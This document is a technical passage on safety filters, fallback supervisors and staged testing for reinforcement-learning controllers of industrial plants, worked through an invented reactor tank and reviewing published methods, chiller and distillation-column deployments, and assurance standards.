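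The size of error that a monitor should detect depends on the fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) designs the monitor and the fallback together. The control system tolerates perception errors up to a stated bound, and the monitor raises an alarm when it predicts that the error will exceed that bound. The tank's switching point of 88 °C allowed for a sensor error of only 0.5 °C, and lowering it to 86 °C increased that allowance to 2.5 °C. A cross-check that detects only errors above 3 °C would therefore miss errors between 2.5 °C and 3 °C, which the switching point doesn't allow for. Engineers could close this gap by lowering the switching point another degree or installing a better sensor. When the cross-check raises an alarm, the supervisor should treat the temperature reading as missing and apply the first of the tank's rules.

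## Safety filters learned from data

An alarm from a monitor does not settle which command the valve should get instead. A safety filter settles this at every reading by choosing the safe command nearest to the proposed one:

$$u^*=\arg\min_{u}\;\|u-u_{prop}\|^2\quad\text{subject to a safety condition on }u,$$

where *u*_prop is the proposed command and *u*\* is the one sent to the actuator. With a single valve the calculation is as easy as it was for the tank's rules. With several actuators, a computer solves a small optimisation problem, called a quadratic program, at each step. The hard part is the safety condition.

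### Barrier functions

A barrier function *h*(*x*) turns the plant's state *x* into a safety margin that is positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. (The certificate that Cao and colleagues audited ran the other way and rose towards danger.) For a plant with regular readings, Choudhary (2025), in *Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots*, gives the condition as

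$$h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(x_t),$$

where α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that the plant may use up in one step. A margin that starts at zero or above can then never become negative.

Suppose the tank's reaction speeds up as it warms, so that between two readings the temperature *T* changes by

$$\Delta T=0.6+0.05\,(T-85)-0.01\,u,$$

where *u* is the valve opening in percent. At 85 °C with the valve at 35%, the tank warms by 0.25 °C per reading, or 1.5 °C a minute. A fully open valve can hold the tank at 93 °C but no higher. The obvious margin, 95 − *T*, therefore fails as a barrier function, because at 94 °C no valve opening keeps the tank from warming past its limit. The margin *h* = 93 − *T* works. With α = 0.02, the condition becomes *u* ≥ 100 − 7(93 − *T*).

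| Temperature | Margin *h* | Smallest opening allowed | Command sent if the controller proposes 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 13 °C | 9% | 35% |
| 85 °C | 8 °C | 44% | 44% |
| 90 °C | 3 °C | 79% | 79% |
| 93 °C | 0 °C | 100% | 100% |

The filter tightens gradually, so the valve does not jump from 35% to fully open. But the required opening rises by 7 points per degree, above the stability limit of 6.4 found in the relay test. The equation leaves out the valve's delay, and this filter could make the temperature oscillate on the real tank.

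For a plant that obeys *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, the same condition in continuous time is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x}\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\ge-\alpha\,h(x).$$

Here *f* is what the plant does by itself and *g* is the effect of the command. Engineers know the slope of *h* because they choose *h*, but they lack the plant's equation, *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*. In the example, *f* is 0.6 + 0.05(*T* − 85) and *g* is −0.01. If warmer coolant weakened *g* to −0.008, a fully open valve could hold the tank only up to 89 °C, and the filter would still accept temperatures from which no valve setting could bring it back.

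### Reachability values

The figure of 93 °C also came from the equation. A reachability value is a systematic way to find such a boundary. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, define it as

$$V(x)=\sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{t\ge0}\,c(x_t^{\pi}),$$

where *c* is the present margin, such as 95 − *T*, and *x*ₜ^π is the state at time *t* under the policy π. The infimum picks out the worst margin the plant will ever have under that policy, and the supremum picks the policy for which this worst margin is best.

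At 90 °C the tank's value is 5 °C, because a fully open valve starts cooling it at once and the margin never shrinks. At 93 °C the value is 2 °C. At 94 °C it is negative, because even with full cooling the tank passes 95 °C about two and a half minutes later. The states with a value of zero or more make up the largest region that any controller could keep safe. The recoverable region of a particular fallback is usually smaller, because the fallback may not take the best actions.

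The value satisfies the equation

$$\min\Big\{c(x)-V(x),\;\max_u\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\Big\}=0 .$$

Either the worst moment is now, or the best available action keeps the worst future margin from shrinking. Engineers again need the plant's equation, this time over the whole range of states. Even with the equation, solving for *V* on a grid soon becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and 17 variables need 10³⁴.

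### Learning a safety score for each action

In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) avoid the equation by using ordinary reinforcement learning to learn a score *Q*(*x*, *u*) for each state *x* and action *u*. The reward for each safe step is between 0 and 1, and is higher the further the plant is from the unsafe region. Entering the unsafe region at step *t* incurs a penalty of 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor.

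Dividing the penalty by γᵗ cancels the discount, so a distant failure counts as much as an immediate one. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the plant is certain to fail in 100 steps. A fixed penalty of 100 would be discounted to 37, while the safe steps before it could add up to 63, so the state could score +26 even though failure is certain. With the scaled penalty, the failure subtracts the full 100 and the score is at most −37. The exact score is therefore positive for every recoverable state and negative for every state from which failure is certain.

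The filter then follows a simple rule:

$$u^*=\begin{cases}u_{prop}&\text{if }Q(x,u_{prop})>\varepsilon,\\ \arg\max_u Q(x,u)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In theory, the threshold ε is zero. This filter replaces a rejected command with the safest one, whereas a safety filter usually chooses the nearest safe one.

The first test used a simulated mass moving along a line, for which the true safe set is known. The learned safe set lay entirely inside it. The second used a simulated car that had to reach a goal without entering a disc in the middle of the course. The figures are averages over ten training runs, with 100 test episodes each:

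| Method | Average return | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 46.4 | 1.7% |
| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation | 13.4 | 85.5% |
| Task policy with the learned filter | 7.1 | 100% |
| Lagrangian relaxation (an adjustable price on violations) | 2.8 | 100% |
| Large fixed penalty | −2.1 | 100% |

The filter did best among the methods with no violations, although results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 3.4 for the filter and 2.3 for Lagrangian relaxation). It also worked with controllers it had not trained alongside, including one that acted at random. The exception was a controller that was trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and stayed safe in 98.8% of episodes. All these figures describe behaviour after training, and Sue and colleagues don't report how many failures occurred during training.

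The team also tested the filter on hardware, which few studies of learned filters do. They used a silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats metal coils inside it, and the filter had to keep the bend below 30°. The team recorded the limb's response to random commands, built a simulator from the data and trained the filter in it. The simulator's typical error was about 15°, half of the permitted range. The filter kept the real limb within bounds on a fixed sequence of movements, but only after the team raised the threshold from 0 to 90, which made the filter very conservative.

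Choudhary adds five hardware trials at each of several thresholds. As the threshold rose, the limb took longer on average to reach the unsafe region, which implies that it did reach that region at some settings. These trials support the claim that a higher threshold is safer, but they don't show how to choose a high enough threshold in advance. Choudhary proposes a search that starts the plant in a chosen state, runs the safety policy for a whole episode, and then moves the starting state towards danger if the plant survives and away from it if not. This is reasonable in a simulator, but on the tank it would require repeated starts from temperatures that might be beyond recovery.

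### Learning the value and its derivatives

Kim and Kim keep the usual form of the filter and learn the missing term directly. Suppose two measurements from the tank at 85 °C show that the margin shrinks by 0.25 °C per reading with the valve open 35% and stays constant with it open 60%. A straight line through these points implies that the margin would shrink by 0.6 °C per reading with the valve closed, and that each percentage point of opening reduces this loss by 0.01 °C. The barrier condition then requires the valve to be open 44%, as before, but the calculation uses no equation for the tank.

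Deep QP Safety Filter does this for all states at once. It records the state, the command, the margin, and the state and margin one step later. One network learns *V* from the relation

$$Q_s(x,u)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le t\le s}c(x_t^u),\;V(x_s^u)\Big\},$$

which is the worst margin if the plant holds command *u* for a time *s* and then acts as safely as possible. A second network learns how fast *V* changes under each command, roughly (*V*(next) − *V*(now))/δ*t*, where δ*t* is the time between readings. This is the product of the slope of *V* and *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, learned as one quantity. Kim and Kim assume that it is a straight line in *u*, which holds for many machines that forces or torques drive. The filter then picks the nearest command that satisfies

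$$\partial V(x,u)+\alpha V(x)\ge0 .$$

If no command does, it takes the one that raises *V* fastest.

All the tests were simulations. On a mass moving along a line, the networks closely matched the exact solution, including its abrupt changes. The other plants were a pendulum on a cart, a double pendulum on a cart and Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. The baselines were PPO without protection, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty on violations, PPO with an earlier kind of learned filter, and a variant of the new filter that switched abruptly to the safest command. Kim and Kim report far fewer failures during learning and higher returns than any baseline, but they show the failures only as curves, without totals. Because the abrupt variant performed poorly, they conclude that switching filters are unsuitable for such unstable machines. This counts against the rule Sue and colleagues use, though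 a slow plant like the tank may tolerate abrupt changes better.

After training, the filter found a permitted command in all of the million calls on each of the simpler plants. On Hopper, it found none in 0.23% of calls. At one call every 10 seconds, about 20 calls a day would rely on the rule for when no safe command exists.

### Learning a model and avoiding its uncertain regions

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, do build a model, but they learn it from data and keep track of where it is unreliable. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, repeats a cycle:

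1. Seven networks learn to predict the next state from the data so far. Where their combined prediction is too uncertain, the method marks the state and action as uncertain.
2. A filter trains entirely inside this learned model. It earns 1 for each step that is both safe and certain, and pays a large penalty, after which the run ends, for a failure or for entering an uncertain region.
3. The controller trains through the filter, both in the model and on the plant, and so collects new data.
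4. The networks retrain on the larger data set. The certain region usually grows, and the next filter can allow more.

For each state, the filter sets a boundary between allowed and forbidden actions. On the tank, this would be a lower or an upper limit on the valve opening. A small penalty on strict boundaries discourages unnecessary restrictions. Training also starts more often from states shortly before a simulated failure, where the filter has the most to learn. Removing this feature increased failures.

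The tests used two simulated plants: a pole on a cart that had to move to a target, and Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six joints to control. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once in each of ten runs on the cart. On both plants it had at least 100 times fewer failures than PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, a learned filter called DH-RL, and a model-based method that ignores safety. Its returns were the highest among the safe methods on the cart and matched those of PPO with the penalty on Walker.

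These are the strongest results of the three methods on failures during learning, but the method started with 30,000 steps of earlier data for the cart and 4 million for Walker. At one reading every 10 seconds, collecting that much data would take three and a half days for the cart and about 15 months for Walker. The data came from controllers that already kept the plants upright, with noise added and every second action replaced by a random one. An operator would be unlikely to let a program set the tank's cooling valve at random every 20 seconds. For Walker, the earlier controller was a partly trained reinforcement learning policy, and the comparison does not count any falls during its training.

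Eisele and colleagues also found that the certain region grew less on Walker than on the cart, and they name exploration in high dimensions as a limitation. In a plant with dozens of measurements, the filter might therefore confine the new controller to roughly what the old one already did.

### From an exact proof to a trained network

Kim and Kim prove that their method converges in what they call the exact setting, where the value function can take any form and every update covers all states and actions. Their proof introduces a discount rate λ, so each update of *V* multiplies the largest error by at most e^(−λδt), and repeated updates shrink it toward zero. The proof holds either the value or its derivative fixed while the other converges. In practice both networks change together, and Kim and Kim support that case only with experiments.

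The discount also makes dangerous states look safer than they are. The discounted value is the worst of a series of weighted averages of the margins, so it is never lower than the true value. Suppose the tank will keep a margin of 10 °C for 20 readings and then exceed its limit by 5 °C, whatever the controller does. The true value is −5 °C. The discounted value is about +8 °C with λδ*t* = 0.1, where training starts, and −4.97 °C with λδ*t* = 0.0001, where it ends. But at that final setting, each update is only guaranteed to remove at least 0.01% of the remaining error. Engineers therefore have to lower the discount slowly during training, and if they stop too early, the filter can overestimate how safe a state is.

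The theorem of Sue and colleagues has a similar gap. It holds for the optimal *Q*, and they acknowledge that a filter with an imperfect *Q* loses its guarantee. Raising the threshold helps if the learned scores are too high everywhere but still in the right order, but not if the network gives a high score to a dangerous state that wasn't in its training data. A threshold high enough to exclude that state would also exclude many good ones.

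Dyna-SAuR aims to keep the system safe with high probability for a limited number of steps, according to the learned model. The trained filter is not guaranteed to achieve this even in the model. The method also needs the model to be right wherever the networks appear certain, but the ensembles described earlier showed that networks can agree closely and still be wrong.

Engineers can check parts of a learned filter against what they know. In Deep QP Safety Filter, the slope of the line in *u* is the effect of the valve on the safety value. If the network gave the tank a negative slope at 90 °C, opening the cooling valve would supposedly make the tank less safe, and the engineers should reject the network. A slope with the right sign and a plausible size is encouraging but far from proof that the network is correct.

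### Where the failures come from

A method needs examples from both sides of 93 °C to learn that this is the highest temperature from which the tank can recover. Anyone can label 96 °C as unsafe without heating the tank that far, but only the tank's response shows whether it can still recover from 92 or 94 °C.

In Deep QP Safety Filter, a training run ends when the plant violates its limit, and that failure is in the data when the next run starts. *FAITH* (2026), which learns a filter for high-dimensional systems, shows that such examples remain necessary as the controller improves. A better controller produces fewer dangerous states, so a filter that learned only from recent data could lose the ability to identify them. FAITH therefore keeps old transitions that were unsafe or close to the boundary.

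One way to protect the hardware is to let the failures happen in simulation, as Sue and colleagues did for the limb. But the filter then learns the simulator's boundary, including any error in it. For the tank, a simulator that put the boundary at 93 °C when it was actually at 89 °C would produce a confident filter that acts too late.

Another option is to use existing records. Kim and Kim note that their method can learn from old data from any controller, but the tank's records contain few examples from near the boundary.

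The third reply is pessimism. Dyna-SAuR treats an unknown state as a failure, so it doesn't have to visit the real boundary. Eisele and colleagues say that this needs a starting point, and call safety without any prior knowledge "an ill-defined problem". If the tank's records stop at 83 °C, such a filter would keep the tank below about 83 °C and extend the range a little at a time, much as SafeOpt does with controller settings. Pessimism seems the most suitable of the three replies for a plant that must not fail. However, a disturbance can still carry the tank to 87 °C, where the filter has had no reliable training. The fallback has to take over there, at a switching point that comes from tests and not from the learned filter.

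### Whether a filter reduces performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce performance, though engineers often assume it does because it stops the controller from trying things. The result applies to a perfect filter, which always sends a command that keeps the plant in the largest region from which it can stay safe forever. If the controller's proposed command would already do so, the filter leaves it unchanged.

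The argument is that the filter can be treated as part of the plant. The controller then acts on a new plant in which every command has a safe effect, so training is safe from the first step. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on this one. Because the filter removes no safe commands, the best policy for the new plant does as well as the best safe policy for the original one. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, training with the filter caused no violations, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered training.

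The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts in the safe region, and that the plant does not change over time. It concerns final performance and does not cover how long training takes.

A perfect filter would leave little margin for error on the tank. The tank can recover from any temperature up to 93 °C, so the filter would allow a completely closed valve at 92 °C, because the next reading would still be 92.95 °C. The barrier filter described above requires the valve to be 93% open there. If the thermometer read 0.5 °C too low, the tank would really be at 92.5 °C, and keeping the valve closed until the next reading would take it to about 93.5 °C, beyond recovery. A filter this permissive is safe only if its boundary is exact, and nobody can guarantee that for a learned filter.

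Learned filters therefore have to be stricter than the filter assumed in the theorem. By the same reasoning, training behind a strict filter should lead to the best policy that the filter allows, but that policy may be much worse than the best safe one. On the simulated car, Sue and colleagues found that a higher threshold increased safety but lowered returns. The theorem shows that this loss comes from the filter's strictness, not from filtering itself, so better data about the plant could recover some of it.

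Using the same filter in training and operation also has practical advantages. A controller trained without the filter may keep proposing commands that the filter rejects, which can make the actuator chatter back and forth. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that including the filter in training reduced this chattering, removed violations during training and improved final performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same filter in both phases critical, because the policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

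*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) tested safety filters added to robot policies that had already learned from human demonstrations. A barrier-function filter often pushed the robot into states that the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy struggled to recover. A filter that only slowed the robot along its intended path achieved a 51% higher task success rate in simulation. On a real robot, policies with this second filter succeeded about 80% of the time with no safety violations. Without any filter, they succeeded about as often but broke a safety limit in every run. Slowing down is a good option for a robot arm, but the tank has no equivalent because its reaction continues at its own pace.

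### Controllers that come to rely on their filter

The advantages of training behind a filter last only while the filter remains. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, to train simulated robots to cross a shared space with a barrier-function filter in place. When they removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

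They give two reasons why a controller trained with a filter can fail without it. First, the filter turns many different proposals into the same safe command. At 85 °C, for example, the tank's barrier filter changes proposals of 0, 20 and 35% to 44%. The resulting temperature and reward are identical, so the algorithm has no reason to prefer 44% to 0%. If the filter is removed and the controller proposes 0%, the tank passes 93 °C in under two minutes. Second, the filter prevented every near-collision, so the controller never learned what to do in one. The results of the Neural Simplex experiments with replaced commands were consistent with this.

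This doesn't contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which requires the policy to operate with the same filter it was trained with. A policy that is optimal with the filter can be dangerous if the filter is removed.

Several remedies train the controller on the consequences of its own proposals. Eisele and colleagues subtract the size of the filter's correction from the reward. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) argues that the size of a correction may be a poor measure of the danger, because a correction of 5 points near the edge of the recoverable region might matter more than one of 30 points in the middle. Its method instead estimates the violations that would have occurred without the filter and trains the controller to keep them within a limit.

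Gadipudi and colleagues train their policy only on the safe commands that the robots carried out. They also generate artificial near-collisions, use the filter to compute the right command for each, and train the policy to imitate it. Policies that sensed only their surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without a filter, while those from an earlier method had collisions in up to 44%. Policies that observed the whole scene had collisions in 7 to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting. The team also flew up to five small quadrotors without a filter.

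A further theorem bounds the effect of imperfect imitation. If the policy's commands fall short of the barrier condition by at most ν at every step, the margin never drops below −ν/α. On the tank, with α = 0.02 per reading and a shortfall of at most 0.02 °C per reading, the temperature could exceed the 93 °C boundary by no more than 1 °C. The tank cannot recover from 94 °C, so the engineers would have to set the barrier at least 1 °C lower. The theorem also assumes the simplest possible equation of motion, in which a command sets a robot's velocity directly, and the filter that acts as the teacher uses the same kind of equation. The method therefore needs a trustworthy filter to transfer into the policy, and it does not provide one for an unknown plant.

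Most industrial plants have little reason to remove the filter. Gadipudi and colleagues had a reason to remove theirs, since a central filter for 20 robots took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, and needed every robot's position. A tank with a reading every 10 seconds has neither problem. Its engineers should worry more about losing the filter by accident, through a crashed program or a bypass that someone forgot to remove. If the filter stops working, the supervisor should hand the valve to the fallback and never let the learned controller continue alone. If engineers change the filter, for example to lower its boundary in summer, they should treat the controller as untested with the new filter, because it learned to work with the old one.

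## Testing the supervisor and putting it into service

Once the engineers have given the tank a fallback, a switching point, rules and monitors, they need to test whether these parts work together. It makes sense to start with tests that cannot affect the plant and to give the learned controller more control authority only as evidence accumulates. The engineers should write down the entry and exit criteria for each stage in advance, because a team under pressure to finish can persuade itself to accept almost any result.

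### Seven stages

For the invented tank, with its switching point at 86 °C, the criteria might be:

| Stage | Start when | Move on when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of records | Rules and thresholds are in writing | The supervisor acts by 86 °C in every recorded cooling fault, with at most one needless handover a month |
| Simulation with wrong models | Replay is complete | Engineers know which model errors take the tank past 95 °C and have ruled them out by measurement |
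| Hardware tests with injected faults | The software is the version that will run on the plant | Every fault produces the expected response in time |
| Shadow mode | The fallback has passed its tests on the plant | Engineers can explain every large disagreement over four weeks |
| Advice to operators | Operators know how to reject a proposal | Four weeks pass without a proposal that operators call unsafe |
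| Narrow authority | Operators have practised the handover | Three months pass without an unexplained handover, and 30 forced handovers succeed |
| Wider authority | Fallback tests cover the wider range | The same results hold after each widening |

Other plants would need other figures, but on any plant a result that nobody can explain should send the project back a stage.

In a replay, the supervisor's program reads old measurements as if they were arriving live. This takes little effort and covers every fault on record. However, the measurements depend on the commands given at the time. If the operators opened the valve at 10:07 but the supervisor would have opened it at 10:04, the readings after 10:04 don't show how the tank would have behaved under the supervisor. Replay can therefore test when the supervisor acts, but not whether the action works.

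Replay can also make a poor predictive model look good. Luo and colleagues found that their networks' predictions often depended only on the state of the plant and not on the chiller settings. The old controller had hardly varied many of the settings, so the networks could predict its records well without using them. The team then wrote a few dozen checks based on expert knowledge and past data. Each check changed one setting, for example by running one chiller instead of two, and compared the predicted effect with the expected one.

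A simulator can show how the tank responds to new commands, but its equations may be wrong, so engineers should test it with deliberate errors in them. Suppose the tank warms 25% faster than the fastest recorded rise, and the further rise after full cooling takes effect grows in proportion. By the earlier calculation, a handover at 86 °C then leads to a peak of 94.6 °C. If full cooling instead takes half a minute longer than expected, the peak is 93.8 °C. With both errors together, the peak is 95.6 °C, which exceeds the limit. Engineers who varied one number at a time would have missed this. Simulation still cannot reveal an effect that nobody included, such as the engine-mounting friction missing from NASA's standard model of the Space Launch System.

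The hardware tests use the real supervisor computer, wiring and valve, with a simulated tank supplying the temperature. The engineers inject faults, which means causing them on purpose. They might freeze the temperature reading at 78 °C, subtract 6 °C from it, delay it by 30 seconds, jam the valve at 40% or cut the power. They can also make the learned controller send 0%, a meaningless value or nothing at all. For each fault, they write down the expected response and the time allowed for it. Unplugging the thermometer tests both the wiring and the program, whereas changing a number inside the program leaves the wiring untested. These tests cover only the faults on the list and cannot show how the real reaction behaves, so the engineers next test the fallback on the plant, starting with warm water, before anyone connects the learned controller.

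Shadow mode can reveal late messages and needless handovers that tidy records may not contain. But the existing controller still runs the tank, so the learned controller's mistakes don't affect it. If the learned controller always proposes a valve opening 5 points too small, the existing controller keeps the tank at 75 °C, and the log shows only a small, steady difference. If the learned controller were running the tank, the same error would warm it and create conditions the controller never encountered in shadow mode.

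When the system gives advice, operators decide whether to enter each proposal. They can explain why a proposal is bad, giving reasons that a log would not contain. They also filter out bad proposals, so the results reflect both the controller and the operators. Operators cannot enter a new valve position every 10 seconds, so the timing also differs from automatic control.

With narrow authority, the learned controller might move the valve by up to 5 points either side of the opening that a PID loop calculates. The PID loop corrects most errors, which makes this stage fairly safe but hides how the learned controller would behave alone. Engineers can use this stage to force handovers at random times, day and night, although nearly all of them will start near 75 °C. Widening the band to 10 points and then 20 covers more conditions, but good results in spring with wide authority are still weak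 evidence of how the system will perform in August.

### How many takeovers are enough

A good learned controller seldom lets the tank get near 86 °C. Months of smooth running are therefore good evidence about the learned controller but provide almost none about the supervisor, and a better controller provides even less. The switching rules that Li and colleagues added to a simulated car never fired. Engineers can get the missing evidence by replacing the learned controller, in simulation and hardware tests, with a program that deliberately shuts the valve, swings it between 20 and 80%, or stops responding.

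The number of tests needed follows from a short calculation. If each takeover fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* takeovers all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 successes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is 0.99%. If the true probability were higher, 300 successes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Six successes, about as many as a year of real cooling faults would provide, give a limit of 39%. Reaching a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 successes with no failures.

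At six cooling faults a year, a failure probability of 1% means a failed takeover about every 17 years, so the tank still needs its separate shutdown system. Waiting for 300 real faults would take 50 years, so nearly all the takeovers have to come from tests. One failure in 300 takeovers raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the engineers then fix the cause, they have a different supervisor, and strictly speaking the count restarts from zero.

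Independent tests are hard to arrange. Suppose engineers run ten tests a day for 30 days, and each day's coolant temperature determines whether that day's tests all succeed or all fail. They have only 30 independent results, and the limit is 9.5%.

The limit also applies only to the conditions sampled. If the fallback fails whenever the coolant is warmer than 25 °C, 300 tests in winter will all succeed. Dividing the 300 tests equally among four combinations of feed and coolant temperature gives a limit of 3.9% for each combination. Getting the limit below 1% for every combination takes about 1,200 tests.

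Recording the peak temperature in each test gives more information than counting passes. If two supervisors pass every test, the one whose tests all peak near 91 °C has a much larger safety margin than the one whose tests peak at 94.8 °C.

### Two chiller plants

Luo and colleagues documented their 2022 experiments unusually well. The learned controller had to keep 24 measured quantities within limits and obey 59 constraints on its actions, such as permitted ranges for water temperature. It could guarantee that its actions met their constraints but could only predict the measured quantities, so the team tolerated small violations of those limits. The building management system then made its own safety checks and could alter a command before it reached the equipment.

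The existing rule-based controller ran each plant by default and served as the fallback. The learned controller took over only after an operator turned a switch. If the learned controller violated a constraint by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, control automatically returned to the rule-based controller. Staff could also remove the learned controller by hand, and the equipment company Trane then had to turn the switch again before it could resume.

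The constraints caused some early problems. Facility managers could easily recognise a violation but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some of their rules contradicted each other and left no permitted action. Others barred the new controller from sensible actions that the old one took. The team found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, which is a good reason to keep logging the old controller's proposals after the new one takes over.

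Each test lasted three months. The two controllers alternated daily, and the team discarded the first two hours after each change so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. The team compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. This is a much better design than comparing one year with the next, and the savings of 9% and 13% are probably not just an effect of the weather. These figures may understate the benefit over an average plant, since engineers had tuned the old controller before the trial. Savings were smaller at high temperatures and loads, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

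The evidence about safety is weaker. The learned controller met the measured constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Luo and colleagues mention that the system sometimes removed the learned controller, but they don't count these handovers, so nobody can calculate a takeover failure rate. DeepMind, Google and Trane built the system, changed its software during the test and measured the results themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the work as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but describes it as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

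### A distillation column and its successors

The chemical company JSR and Yokogawa let a learned controller run a distillation column in Japan for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The controller had to adjust two valves to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, even when rain or snow disturbed the process. Operators had been setting the valves by hand because PID and more advanced conventional control had failed to do this.

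The preparation resembled the stages above and took most of an 18-month project. According to Yokogawa (2022), the companies built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it. They checked the policy against past records, including what it did when problems occurred, and then against live data. They also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a later customer story, adds that operators entered the proposed valve positions themselves before the controller took over.

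The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place, and the companies planned how to respond to a malfunction. Staff could stop the learned controller and return to normal operation, which for these two valves presumably meant setting them by hand again. The plant's safety instruments provided further protection.

Yokogawa reports that the products met their specifications and that the controller needed essentially no human intervention. A trial without interventions is encouraging evidence about the controller, but it does not test the fallback. During the 35 days, though, several operators telephoned to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

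Yokogawa (2023) later reported that the controller had run for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and the plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it. The controller used 40% less steam than manual control had. Yokogawa describes no correction for weather or production rate, so this comparison is weaker than the one between alternating days at the chiller plants. Plant staff put the controller's reliability at 100%. But by the same arithmetic as for takeovers, a year without a failure is compatible with a true rate of up to three a year.

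The main later deployment is at the Fadhili gas plant, where Yokogawa introduced its agents in three phases until they controlled the core of the gas-cleaning process. Besides the savings in steam and amine, Yokogawa reports about 5% less power use and far fewer manual interventions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* says that the method needs no predefined model, but also that the project began with engineers testing the agents against many disturbances in a detailed simulator. So the learning algorithm may be model-free, but the safety case still depended on a model. The existing interlocks again stayed in place.

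None of these chemical-plant figures comes from an outside evaluator, but the technology is becoming an ordinary product. Yokogawa (2026) announced in November a version of its CENTUM plant control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard. Buyers could get better evidence by alternating controllers, as Luo and colleagues did, and having an outside party specify the analysis in advance. They should also ask how many handovers occurred and under what conditions each began.

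### What assurance documents ask for

Aviation has a standard for supervisors of this kind, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It covers run-time assurance, which keeps a function within safe bounds while it operates. Engineers usually use design-time assurance instead, assessing the risk from each component's failure and showing before flight that the aircraft meets its safety objectives. This may be impossible for a complex function such as a neural network, so the standard provides an architecture for using functions that were not developed to traditional aerospace standards.

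This moves the burden of proof to the supervisor. According to the scope of the ASTM standard, the run-time assurance components must meet their own design-assurance requirements, and the standard gives requirements and best practices for determining the safe boundaries and how much the system covers. For the tank, engineers would have to develop and test the thermometer, switching logic and fallback carefully, but the learned controller could remain a black box. The standard does not supply the safe boundaries themselves, so engineers without a model still have to find them by measurement.

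The first edition of the ASTM standard, from 2017, covered only unmanned aircraft. It gave guidance on providing the civil aviation authority with evidence that a supervisor keeps flight acceptably safe. The current edition applies to aircraft systems in general. ASTM approved it in July 2021, published it that November, and still lists it as active.

For other industries, the nearest equivalent is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a system responding correctly, for example by shutting equipment down. The report covers conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, as most of the tank's supervisor does. It also covers AI used inside a safety function, which would include a safety filter learned from data. Engineers who replace a simple rule with a learned filter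 therefore have to make a harder safety argument, even if the filter performs better in tests.

The testing company Nemko points out that TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but imposes no requirements. A company can't use it as a certificate. ISO and IEC are developing a successor series, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the guidance applies to all types of AI, gives specific details on machine learning, and considers how security threats can affect safety.

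### What to retest after a change

Test results describe a particular controller, supervisor and plant. For the tank, the minimum after each kind of change might be:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained controller | Replay, shadow mode and narrow authority, with new monitor thresholds |
| New or recalibrated sensor | Faults injected into that sensor, the switching-point calculation, monitor thresholds and shadow mode |
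| Modified or cleaned plant | Fallback tests, the relay test and the switching point, then every stage from shadow mode onwards |
| Changed rule, filter or fallback | Replay, simulation, hardware tests and the takeover count, then narrow authority |

The fallback's test results remain valid after the controller is retrained, but only for the conditions in which those tests began. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so their controller changed during the experiment, and they could not repeat months of trials each night. They combined their checks on the effect of individual settings into a single score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model. For the tank, a similar check could reject any retrained controller that closes the cooling valve as the temperature rises.

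Even a correct sensor adjustment can cause trouble. In one of the chiller plants, a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, which had a limit of 45 °F. The learned controller compensated by setting the chiller to 47 °F. If a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer and the controller had kept the same setting, the supply would have risen to 47 °F and broken the limit. A new sensor can also respond more slowly. If the tank's new thermometer lags by 30 seconds while the tank warms at 1.5 °C a minute, it reads 0.75 °C too low, and the first switching-point calculation allowed for only 0.5 °C.

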